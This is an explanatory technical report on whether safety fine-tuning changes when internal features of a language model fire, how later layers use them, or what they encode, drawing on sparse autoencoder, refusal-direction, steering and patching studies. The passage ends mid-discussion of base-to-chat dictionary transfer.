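# Does safety fine-tuning change when a feature fires or what it encodes?

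## What a feature is and what safety fine-tuning does to a model

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that makes it decline harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The result, the base model, continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training" for techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Safety fine-tuning is one of these techniques.

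Safety fine-tuning visibly changes a model's behaviour. A base model asked to help with a burglary may answer, or may add more requests in the same style, while the chat model apologises and declines. It is harder to establish what changed inside the network to produce the refusal, and researchers disagree about it. Their evidence is mostly measurements of the network's internal values.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

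A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call it the residual stream, because each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at layer $l$ for the token at position $t$ as

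$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The two added terms come from attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every token before it, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the current stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the stream at a given token and layer as holding everything the model has computed about that token so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

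### Features

A feature is a property of the input, or of the planned output, that a model represents by a neuron or by a direction in its activations. A feature for "this request is harmful" has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present at a given token and layer. The activation should be near zero when a user asks how to kill the lights in a room (a harmless example from Zhao and colleagues) and higher when a user asks how to poison a neighbour. The feature also has a direction, a vector $d$. When the feature fires with activation $a$, it adds $a \cdot d$ to the residual stream.

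Later layers can pick up that contribution by taking a dot product with a vector close to $d$. They may then start an apology, or they may do nothing with it. In principle, training could change either when the feature fires or which vector it writes, without changing the other.

A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single feature. Models appear to represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active at once and their directions can overlap slightly without much interference. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* expresses this as $h = Wx + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $W$ are feature directions, $x$ holds their activations and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $x$ has more entries than $h$, so the activations can be recovered only because most of them are zero.

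### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application, mainly to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. The usual form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses, has an encoder and a decoder:

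$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the language model. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$ of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder approximates $x$ as $\hat{x}$ by adding up a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The $i$-th number in $f(x)$ is the activation of the $i$-th dictionary entry, and the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that entry's direction.

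Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping $f(x)$ sparse. Many SAEs encourage sparsity with a penalty on the size of the entries, while TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compares base and chat models using TopK SAEs with 65,536 entries, of which 100 can be active at any token.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, calls these dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model itself may have. The distinction matters because a latent is a candidate for a feature, and the SAE may have split one feature across several latents or missed it altogether.

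Comparing models is also difficult because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the order of an SAE's decoder columns is arbitrary, and a column can be stretched without changing the reconstruction if the matching activation shrinks by the same factor. Latent 4,000 in an SAE for the base model therefore has no particular relation to latent 4,000 in a separately trained SAE for the chat model. Activation strengths can't be compared either unless the columns have a common length. Galichin and colleagues handle the scaling by resetting every column to length one after each training step.

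### The refusal direction

Some directions need no dictionary. If a researcher already knows which contrast matters, averaging will do. Galichin and colleagues set out the calculation for refusal, following a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They run the chat model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream $x^{(l)}(t)$ at layer $l$ for each prompt $t$, at the last token before the reply. Then they take the two means and subtract:

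$$\mu^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(t)$$

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)} - \nu^{(l)}$$

Averaging reduces the effect of what is specific to single prompts, and subtraction removes what both sets share, such as being an instruction in English. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies this method to 450 prompts of each kind and divides the result by its length, leaving only its direction.

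The vector $r$ picks up anything that separates the two sets. In a well-trained chat model the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so $r$ may stand for "this is harmful", for "I am about to refuse", or for a mixture. (In a base model, which has had no training to refuse, the same subtraction presumably gives mostly a difference in subject matter.)

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a chat model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had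 a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, new requests had an average similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them.

A difference of means shows only a correlation. To test what a direction causes, researchers use steering, which means adding the vector to the stream while the model runs, $h' = h + v$, and observing how the output changes. Activation patching is a related test that uses values from the model's own runs. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request and stores the stream at, say, layer 15 and the last token, then runs it on a harmless request and inserts the stored value at the same place. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the stored value is enough to cause refusal. Steering can push the stream to values it would never reach on its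 own. Patching avoids some of that risk because the inserted value did occur, although on another input.

### From base model to chat model

The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are an unusually well documented example of the whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of selected data in "midtraining", and then, for the 7-billion-parameter version, on another 50 billion tokens of long documents. Three kinds of post-training follow.

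Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example replies. It applies the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, to the reply by lowering $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for prompt $x$ and reply $y$. When the prompt is harmful, the reply is a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides these refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains it. When the statement comes first, much of the training must go toward making a few opening tokens likely after a harmful request and unlikely after other requests.

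Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. On a harmful prompt the preferred reply would be the refusal; on a harmless prompt that merely sounds alarming, it would be the helpful answer.

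In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies and a scorer grades them. *WildTrace* (2026), which put Olmo 3 7B through all three kinds of training, sampled eight answers to each prompt at this stage. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, so a prompt on which all eight score the same provides no training signal. For mathematics, the scorer can be a program that checks the result, but safety requires a judgement, which another model usually makes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B, first using SFT to train it to recall and reason over written safety policies, then RL with a safety-aware judge.

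*WildTrace* used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $1 \times 10^{-6}$, eighty times smaller, for both DPO and RL. This difference alone doesn't establish that SFT causes most of the change inside the network, because how far the weights move also depends on other factors.

The order of post-training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and RL for OLMo 2, and SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5, while one variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL. Developers also tend to mix safety examples with mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. A difference between a base model and its chat model therefore reflects all of post-training, and attributing it to safety fine-tuning takes extra work. Base models can also have been trained on instruction data already. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included it in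 Olmo 3's midtraining, before the base model was finished.

### The chat template

A base model takes plain text, while a chat model takes a conversation that software must first convert into a single sequence of tokens. The chat template does this with special tokens that mark where each user or assistant turn begins and ends. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of post-training relies on this formatting.

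The template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. In the Llama 3.1 template, which *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces, these are a marker that closes the user's turn and a short header that names the assistant. The tokens are the same for every request, so they add no information about it, but attention lets the model gather information about the request at their positions. The stream at the last position produces the first token of the reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model that does not reason in writing first has to determine by then whether it will refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that three chat models refused harmful requests less often without these tokens.

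Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues used four such models to generate five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation between refusing and complying, so at least part of the decision happens inside the chain, after the template tokens.

The template tokens may mean nothing to a base model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose turn markers kept their random initial vectors until midtraining. In the larger model, the mismatch with ordinary tokens then destabilised training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found untrained special tokens in many models, but it also found that some tokens expected to be untrained had evidently appeared in the training data, probably because code repositories and guides quote them.

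This makes a fair comparison difficult at the position where refusal forms. A researcher can either feed the base model a template it never learned or use plain text, which gives the two models different inputs. Galichin and colleagues chose plain text, reading the chat model at the last template token and the base model at a line break after the request. If a feature then fires in only one model, the difference could come from the weights, the input, or both. The problem is probably milder for some model families. Galichin and colleagues attribute the small gap they measured between Qwen2.5's base and chat models to the amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

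### One refusal, several possible causes

Suppose a base model answers a harmful request and its chat version refuses. Three different changes could produce the same refusal. Fine-tuning may have made an existing harmful-request feature fire where it previously didn't. The feature may instead fire as before, while later layers now respond to it by producing a refusal. Or fine-tuning may have created a representation that the base model lacked.

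In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, one behaviour had two internal causes. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when they added the harmfulness direction and up to 100% when they added the refusal direction, so a count of refusals would barely distinguish the two interventions. To separate them, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, whereas the refusal direction mainly made it refuse.

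Much of the earlier argument about post-training nevertheless relied on evidence from models' behaviour. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, for example, holds that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use with a user. Its best-known support is LIMA, a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced a competitive chat model. Galichin and colleagues object that such results leave the mechanism unexplained. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples might make an existing feature fire in new contexts, or it might change what later layers do with that feature. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the model's internal values before and after fine-tuning.

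## The three hypotheses and what each predicts

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires a list of the quantities that could differ. For a single feature the list is short. At token $t$ the feature reads the residual stream $h_t$ along a direction $r$ and fires with activation $a_t$. It then writes $a_t$ times a direction $d$ back into the stream, and each unit of activation moves some output $s$ by an amount $g_t$:

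$$a_t = \sigma(r \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \text{write} = a_t\,d, \qquad \text{effect on } s = g_t\,a_t$$

The function $\sigma$ returns zero below a threshold set by the offset $b$. For refusal, $s$ can be a score, computed at the last prompt token, that determines whether the reply begins with an apology.

Under the timing hypothesis, fine-tuning changes $a$ but leaves $r$, $d$ and $g$ unchanged. Under the gating hypothesis, it changes $g$, so the feature fires as before but later parts of the model use the signal differently. Under the content hypothesis, it changes $r$ or $d$, or adds a feature with its own $r$ and $d$.

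### Reading, writing and effect

In an MLP neuron, $r$ and $d$ are the input and output weights. For an SAE latent, they are a researcher's estimates, with $r$ taken from the encoder and $d$ from the decoder. Most earlier work identified a latent with $d$ alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats it as the pair, because reading and writing are distinct operations and either can be interpretable without the other.

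Liu and Deng found that what a latent reads for and what it writes can differ widely in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each latent's $r$ with the vectors that represent input tokens, and its $d$ with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In the earliest layers, many latents read for a coherent group of words, such as the variants of one word, but almost none wrote towards such a group. After the first third of the network, a negligible share read for one, and by the last layer more than half wrote towards one. Fine-tuning could therefore change what a feature responds to without changing what it writes, or the reverse.

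The effect $g$ is harder to pin down because it depends on the rest of the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a substitute model in which it has an exact value. They replaced the MLPs with sparse features and, for each prompt, froze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The direct effect of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ is then a product:

$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\,w_{i \to j}$$

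The weight $w_{i \to j}$ is the sum of every linear path from the directions that $i$ writes to the direction that $j$ reads, including paths through attention heads. A difference in this weight between two models may come from any layer along the way, from the attention pattern on that prompt, or from $d$ itself. Only a change in $g$ with $r$ and $d$ held fixed counts as a gating change.

Even within one model, $g$ varies from prompt to prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts where it was active, and compared how the model's output scores changed. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. The effects were most scattered for latents involved in copying something from the prompt or following a rule stated there, as one would expect,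 since the thing to be copied differs each time. A study of gating therefore has to measure $g$ on the same prompts in both models. Otherwise, a difference between prompts could look like a result of training.

### Which inputs, which positions, and how much

Fine-tuning can change when a feature fires by changing which inputs activate it or which token positions it fires at. A harm feature that used to miss requests about forging prescriptions may begin to fire on them. Or it may respond to the same requests as before but fire at the last prompt token as well as on the incriminating word. These changes call for different recordings. A researcher who records only the last token and sees a feature become active there can't tell whether it was inactive throughout the prompt in the base model or had fired ten tokens earlier. Recording only the highest activation in the prompt can miss a feature's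 spread to a new position, because the maximum may stay the same.

A level shift also changes $a$, but by about the same amount in every context. Suppose a feature fires at 1.5 at the end of harmful requests and 0.5 at the end of harmless ones, and the model refuses above 2. Raising both by 1 gives 2.5 and 1.5, so the model now refuses only the harmful requests. The feature separates the two kinds of request no better than before. The difference of means along it is 1 in both models, so a researcher who looks only at that difference will miss the shift. The "feature drift" that Galichin and colleagues propose covers firing in different contexts and firing with different intensity, so it includes both timing changes and level shifts.

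### One refusal, worked three ways

Take a model that refuses when its score at the last prompt token exceeds 2, and a user who asks how to poison a neighbour. In the base model a harm feature fires at 4 on "poison" and at 0 on the last token. Later layers would add 1 to the score for each unit of the feature at the last token, but nothing carries the signal there from "poison", so $g$ is 1 at the end and 0 at the word. The score is $0 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 0$, and the model answers. Fine-tuning then does one of the following:

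- (a) The harm feature fires at 4 at the last token as well. The score is $0 \times 4 + 1 \times 4 = 4$.
- (b) The feature fires exactly as before, but an attention head now carries its signal from "poison" to the end with weight 0.8. The score is $0.8 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 3.2$.
- (c) The harm feature and its effect stay as they were, and a new feature fires at 3 at the last token, with an effect of 1 per unit. The score is 3.

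All of these models refuse, but in case (a) the base model's later layers must already turn a harm signal at the last token into a refusal. Otherwise, the new firing would have no effect. This could be true, since text written by people presumably contains many scenes in which someone declines a request. If it is, steering the base model with $4d$ at the last token should make it refuse. If the model doesn't refuse, a timing change can't be the whole explanation.

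The cases differ inside the model. Each swap in the table joins the lower part of one model to the upper part of the other. The cut in both models is just above the layer where the harm feature is recorded and below the attention head in (b). The new feature in (c) arises below the cut. The last row adds a level shift of 3 for comparison.

| What training did | Harm feature on "poison" / at the end | Directions | Chat model below, base model above | Base model below, chat model above |
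|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 4 / 0 | – | – | – |
| (a) Timing | 4 / 4 | $r$ and $d$ unchanged | score 4, refuses | score 0, answers |
| (b) Gating | 4 / 0 | $r$ and $d$ unchanged | score 0, answers | score 3.2, refuses |
| (c) Content | 4 / 0 | old ones unchanged, a new one active at the end | score 3 or 0, depending on whether the base model responds to the new direction | score 0, answers |
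| Level shift | 7 / 3, and 3 at the end of harmless requests | $r$ and $d$ unchanged | score 3, refuses | score 0, answers |

Recording the harm feature distinguishes (a) from the other two hypotheses, but it gives the same numbers for (b) and (c). To separate (b) from (c), a researcher has to look for directions that the base model doesn't use, or swap parts between the base and fine-tuned models. Researchers can detect a level shift by testing harmless requests. The feature started at zero at the end of every prompt, so the shift makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

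Recordings can also mislead when a direction moves. Suppose the feature in the chat model still fires at 4, but along a direction whose cosine similarity with the old one is 0.757. An instrument that keeps the old $r$ reads $4 \times 0.757 \approx 3.0$. The change in what the feature encodes then looks like a weaker activation or, if the threshold is high enough, like no activation. A new feature at right angles to every direction in the old dictionary would produce no reading.

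Training may also change several of these quantities at once, and then their effects multiply. The change in one feature's contribution is

$$\Delta(g a) = g\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta g + \Delta a\,\Delta g$$

where $a$ and $g$ on the right are the base model's values. If both go from 1 to 2, the contribution goes from 1 to 4 and the model refuses. With either change alone it reaches 2, which does not exceed the threshold. A swap that moves only the new firing fails to produce a refusal, and so does one that moves only the new effect. Two negative results of this kind are compatible with timing and gating both being necessary.

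### What a swap leaves behind

A part swapped into another model also still takes its inputs from that model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, encountered this problem in a different behaviour, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the responsible attention heads into a fine-tuned model, and its tendency to follow the hint barely changed. They concluded only that the difference isn't in those weights, since the copied heads still read inputs from the fine-tuned model's other layers.

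Exchanging attention patterns had a much larger effect. In two model families, Gupta and colleagues compared a DPO checkpoint with the RL checkpoint trained from it, and ran each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For one type of hint, this moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

The reason that these two swaps can disagree lies in how a head works. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write a head's output as

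$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$$

The attention pattern $A$ determines which positions the head takes information from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what it reads there and what it writes at the destination. In case (b), fine-tuning may have left the head's copying operation unchanged and only raised its attention from the last token to "poison". That attention depends on queries and keys, which the head computes from the residual stream. The cause may therefore lie in earlier layers, in which case copying only the head's weights would not capture it.

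Gupta and colleagues summarize their result as a change in "when and how strongly" models use an existing circuit, which covers both timing and gating as this report uses those terms.

### Gating at one layer is timing at the next

The table assumed a recording below the attention head. Case (b) may look quite different if the recording is taken above the head. If the head writes along $d$, the stream at the last token then contains $3.2d$. In a dictionary fitted to that later layer, with a latent that reads and writes along the same direction, the old harm feature will fire at 3.2 instead of the base model's 0, which is by definition a timing change. The result of the swap also changes, because with the cut above the head, the chat model's lower part and the base model's upper part together refuse, as in case (a).

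None of this depends on the particular numbers. In the substitute models of Ameisen and colleagues, the input to a later feature, before its threshold, is the sum of everything that earlier features send it:

$$p_j = \sum_i a_i\,w_{i \to j}$$

If $w_{i \to j}$ increases while every $a_i$ stays the same, feature $j$ fires more. This is a gating change for feature $i$ and a timing change for feature $j$. Because the method freezes attention, the sum would include the $4 \times 0.8$ that the head carries in case (b) but would not explain why the weight is 0.8.

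For the same pair of models, the choice of layer determines which hypothesis the evidence supports. If fine-tuning has barely moved the token embeddings, the two models start from nearly the same vectors, and any difference in behaviour must come from what later layers do with them. Recordings from early enough in the network will therefore show gating. In the last layers, the direction for an opening word such as "Sorry" already existed in the base model, and the chat model merely activates it on other prompts, so recordings there will show timing. A claim that "existing features fire differently" should therefore specify the layer where they were recorded.

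The distinction between gating and content is not sharp either. If the head in (b) writes along a direction that the base model never used, a later recording will show a new feature, as in (c). A patching experiment can still separate the two by inserting the harm feature at 4 on an ordinary word in a harmless request. In (b), the head carries the feature forward and the score rises to 3.2. In (c), the score stays at 0, provided the new feature gets its input from somewhere other than the old one. If it gets its input from the old feature, (b) and (c) describe the same mechanism.

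A single head with a weight of 0.8 is also a great simplification. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced which components write the refusal signal at the position where the Olmo 3 7B chat model starts its reply. The top head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs also contributed 38% of what was written at that position. Because the mechanism is spread across so many components and layers, part of it is likely to lie below a single recording layer and part above.

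### Whether firing can change without content

A more basic objection is that the timing hypothesis is incoherent. In practice, as Liu and Deng describe it, researchers interpret a latent by collecting the passages where it fires most strongly, often giving them to a language model, and taking the summary as the latent's meaning. Suppose this procedure defines a feature's content rather than just discovering it. The harm feature in case (a) used to fire on harmful words and now also fires at the end of harmful requests. Then its content has changed because the set of contexts has changed, and "the same feature firing at another time" is a contradiction.

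The strength of this objection depends on how finely one describes the contexts in which the feature fires. In case (a), every firing still accompanies a harmful request, so "this request is harmful" is a fair label both before and after fine-tuning. The objection is stronger when fine-tuning changes the kinds of input the feature fires on. If the feature starts firing on all medical questions, the old label is wrong. One could say the feature still means "harmful" and has only become unreliable, but that requires a standard of meaning other than when the feature fires.

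One such standard is the written direction, which treats a feature as what it puts into the stream and $a$ as only a record of how much the model puts there. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) favors the decoder because it has to reproduce the activations themselves, whereas the encoder may pick up signals that help it discriminate but aren't part of the feature. Interventions by Liu and Deng offer some support. They zeroed the activations of latents whose $d$ pointed towards a coherent group of output words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the score of the associated word more than removing a comparison latent of matched size at the same position did. The written direction thus predicted what the latent did. But only about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models met their criterion for coherence, so for most latents $d$ can't be interpreted this way from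 output words.

A direction also has meaning only through the components that read it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Every $d$ would change but still encode the same content. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that the coordinates aren't quite so arbitrary in trained models, and they tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser. Fine-tuning also starts from the base model's weights, which makes a wholesale rotation unlikely. But a feature and the components that read it could still rotate together, and a low cosine similarity alone can't distinguish that from a change of meaning.

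Another reply is that content is whatever information can be decoded from the activations. If a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the model still represents the difference. A rotation doesn't affect this standard, because one can train a new probe for the rotated model. However, the standard applies to the model as a whole rather than to an individual feature. In the worked example, a probe on "poison" would succeed in the base model and all of its descendants. A probe restricted to the last token would fail in the base model and succeed in case (a), even though we assume there that the harm feature has kept its meaning.

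The remaining candidate is causal effect, which defines a feature's content as what it makes the model do. This standard separates timing from content, since in case (a) each unit of the feature at a given position has the same effect as before. But it merges gating with content, because in case (b) the feature's effect on "poison" went from 0 to 0.8, so by this standard its content changed. Defining content by firing instead merges timing with content. The written direction is the only standard here that keeps all three hypotheses separate, but it counts a change in $r$ alone as timing, while the formal definition given earlier counts it as content.

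### When the standards disagree

The tokens that activate a latent can differ from the tokens it promotes in the output, even without further fine-tuning. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents from the Gemma 2 models in two ways. The input score measures how often the tokens that activate a latent most strongly are among the words its decoder direction points to. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of those words. Few latents scored high on both.

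One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Its output score is close to zero, and when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair" and related tokens, none of which are among the tokens that activate it most, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write fluently about a girl's hair. Labelling this latent by its effect would give "hair", while labelling it by the words it fires on would give something else. Arad and colleagues found high input scores mostly in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, so how much the two standards conflict probably depends on which layers a study records.

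Fine-tuning produces a similar conflict on a larger scale. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the representation of moral content in Olmo 3 7B through 25 states of training, using directions that separate moral from neutral texts. Supervised fine-tuning turned these directions by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base model's, and later stages left them there. Content therefore changed if judged by direction, but not if judged by decodable information, since a probe classified moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 states. The probe used a somewhat broader set of directions than the ones that turned. Its accuracy was already 100% early in pretraining, so it could hardly show an improvement, but it does rule out any large loss.

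Measuring causal effect gives a further answer, which depends on the output measured. Reblitz-Richardson patched moral directions between 42 pairs of matched requests in the chat model and measured what share of a full patch's effect this reproduced. As the number of patched directions increased from one to 16, the share for moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66. The share for refusal was 0.27 with three directions and 0.24 with 16, about the same as with a single harm direction. Most of the moral content that a probe can read, and that the model uses in its own judgements, seems to have little influence on whether it refuses. The evidence for a gap between the two outputs is weak, since the study's interval for the overall contrast runs from −0.07 to 0.39, but the flat curve for refusal appeared in both batches of pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions carried 0.85 of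 the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement.

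## Recording the same features before and after training

The simplest way to compare a base model with its chat model is to read features from both using the same SAE, direction or single neuron. Researchers usually fit the SAE or direction to one of the models, run both models on the same prompts, and compare how strongly each feature fires. If a harm latent is inactive at the end of harmful requests in the base model but active there in the chat model, the recording shows a change in when the latent fires.

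Changes in what a feature encodes are much harder to detect this way, because the directions being measured all come from one model. If training moves a feature's direction, the recording shows only that the old feature fires more or less strongly. An SAE's reconstruction error offers another clue, since it should grow if the chat model uses directions missing from the SAE's dictionary. But a large dictionary can hide a new direction. The dictionaries that Galichin and colleagues trained hold 65,536 directions for residual streams of a few thousand dimensions, so some combination of old directions can come close to almost any new one. A new feature would then look like several old ones firing together in an unfamiliar combination.

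Fixed instruments therefore bias results toward the timing hypothesis. A study that uses one has to show that its result could have come out differently.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

Early evidence suggested that an SAE trained on one model works on the other. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's middle-layer residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction of it and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE from the base model did about as well as one from the chat model. The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. It also failed on rare tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, and these errors spread. Kissane and colleagues took the general success as a sign that the two models' residual streams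 are very similar.

Galichin and colleagues think similarity is only part of the explanation. They tested six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B parameters, Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They trained SAEs for each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining corpus. They then measured how much of the activations' variance each SAE failed to reconstruct.

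Switching the text from SlimPajama to chatbot conversations while still running the base model raised the unexplained share by about 5%. Running the chat model on those conversations added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. For the Qwen2.5 models, the unexplained share rose very little at either step.

For comparison, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries directly on the chat models. These did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. But the chat dictionaries were also trained on conversations, unlike the base dictionaries, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from the difference between the models. Training a base-model dictionary on conversations would have separated the two causes.

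An average over all tokens can also hide new content. Suppose safety training added a feature that fires on one token in a hundred and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. A dictionary that missed this feature would lose only $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$ of the total variance. Refusal features may well be this rare, since they matter mainly around the start of a reply to a harmful request. Good average reconstruction therefore makes a wholesale replacement of the model's features unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few new ones.

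### What changes at the tokens that diverge

Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same 10 million SlimPajama tokens and kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. If the activations were nearly identical everywhere, transfer would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about which features fire. Across models, they kept a median of 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers.

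On these tokens they computed two ratios. The Explained Ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}$$

A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of active latents:

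$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per activation, an IR of 0.1 means the two models share about 18, and an IR of 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes which features fire, but that the dictionary still covers what the chat model represents.

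The Explained Ratio is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the filter makes a low value likely. The squared distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ is $2(1-c)$, which is 0.2 at the cutoff of 0.9 and grows as the similarity falls. An SAE that misses 14% of an activation's squared length would score $0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7$ at the cutoff and about 0.3 at a cosine similarity of 0.77. Ordinary reconstruction error could therefore produce the whole observed range.

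The ratio shows that the dictionary still works where the models diverge. But when ER is 0.7, the part that the SAE misses is 70% as large, in squared length, as the difference between the models. The missed part could be the usual noise of sparse reconstruction, and some of it could be content that the base model never had.

The Intersection Ratio is more direct evidence of changed firing, but it lacks a baseline. A small disturbance can swap the latents near the TopK cutoff without meaningfully changing what the model represents. A baseline would count the latents still shared after the base activation moves as far as fine-tuning moves it, but in a random direction. If that also left only 18 to 67 in common, the ratio would provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

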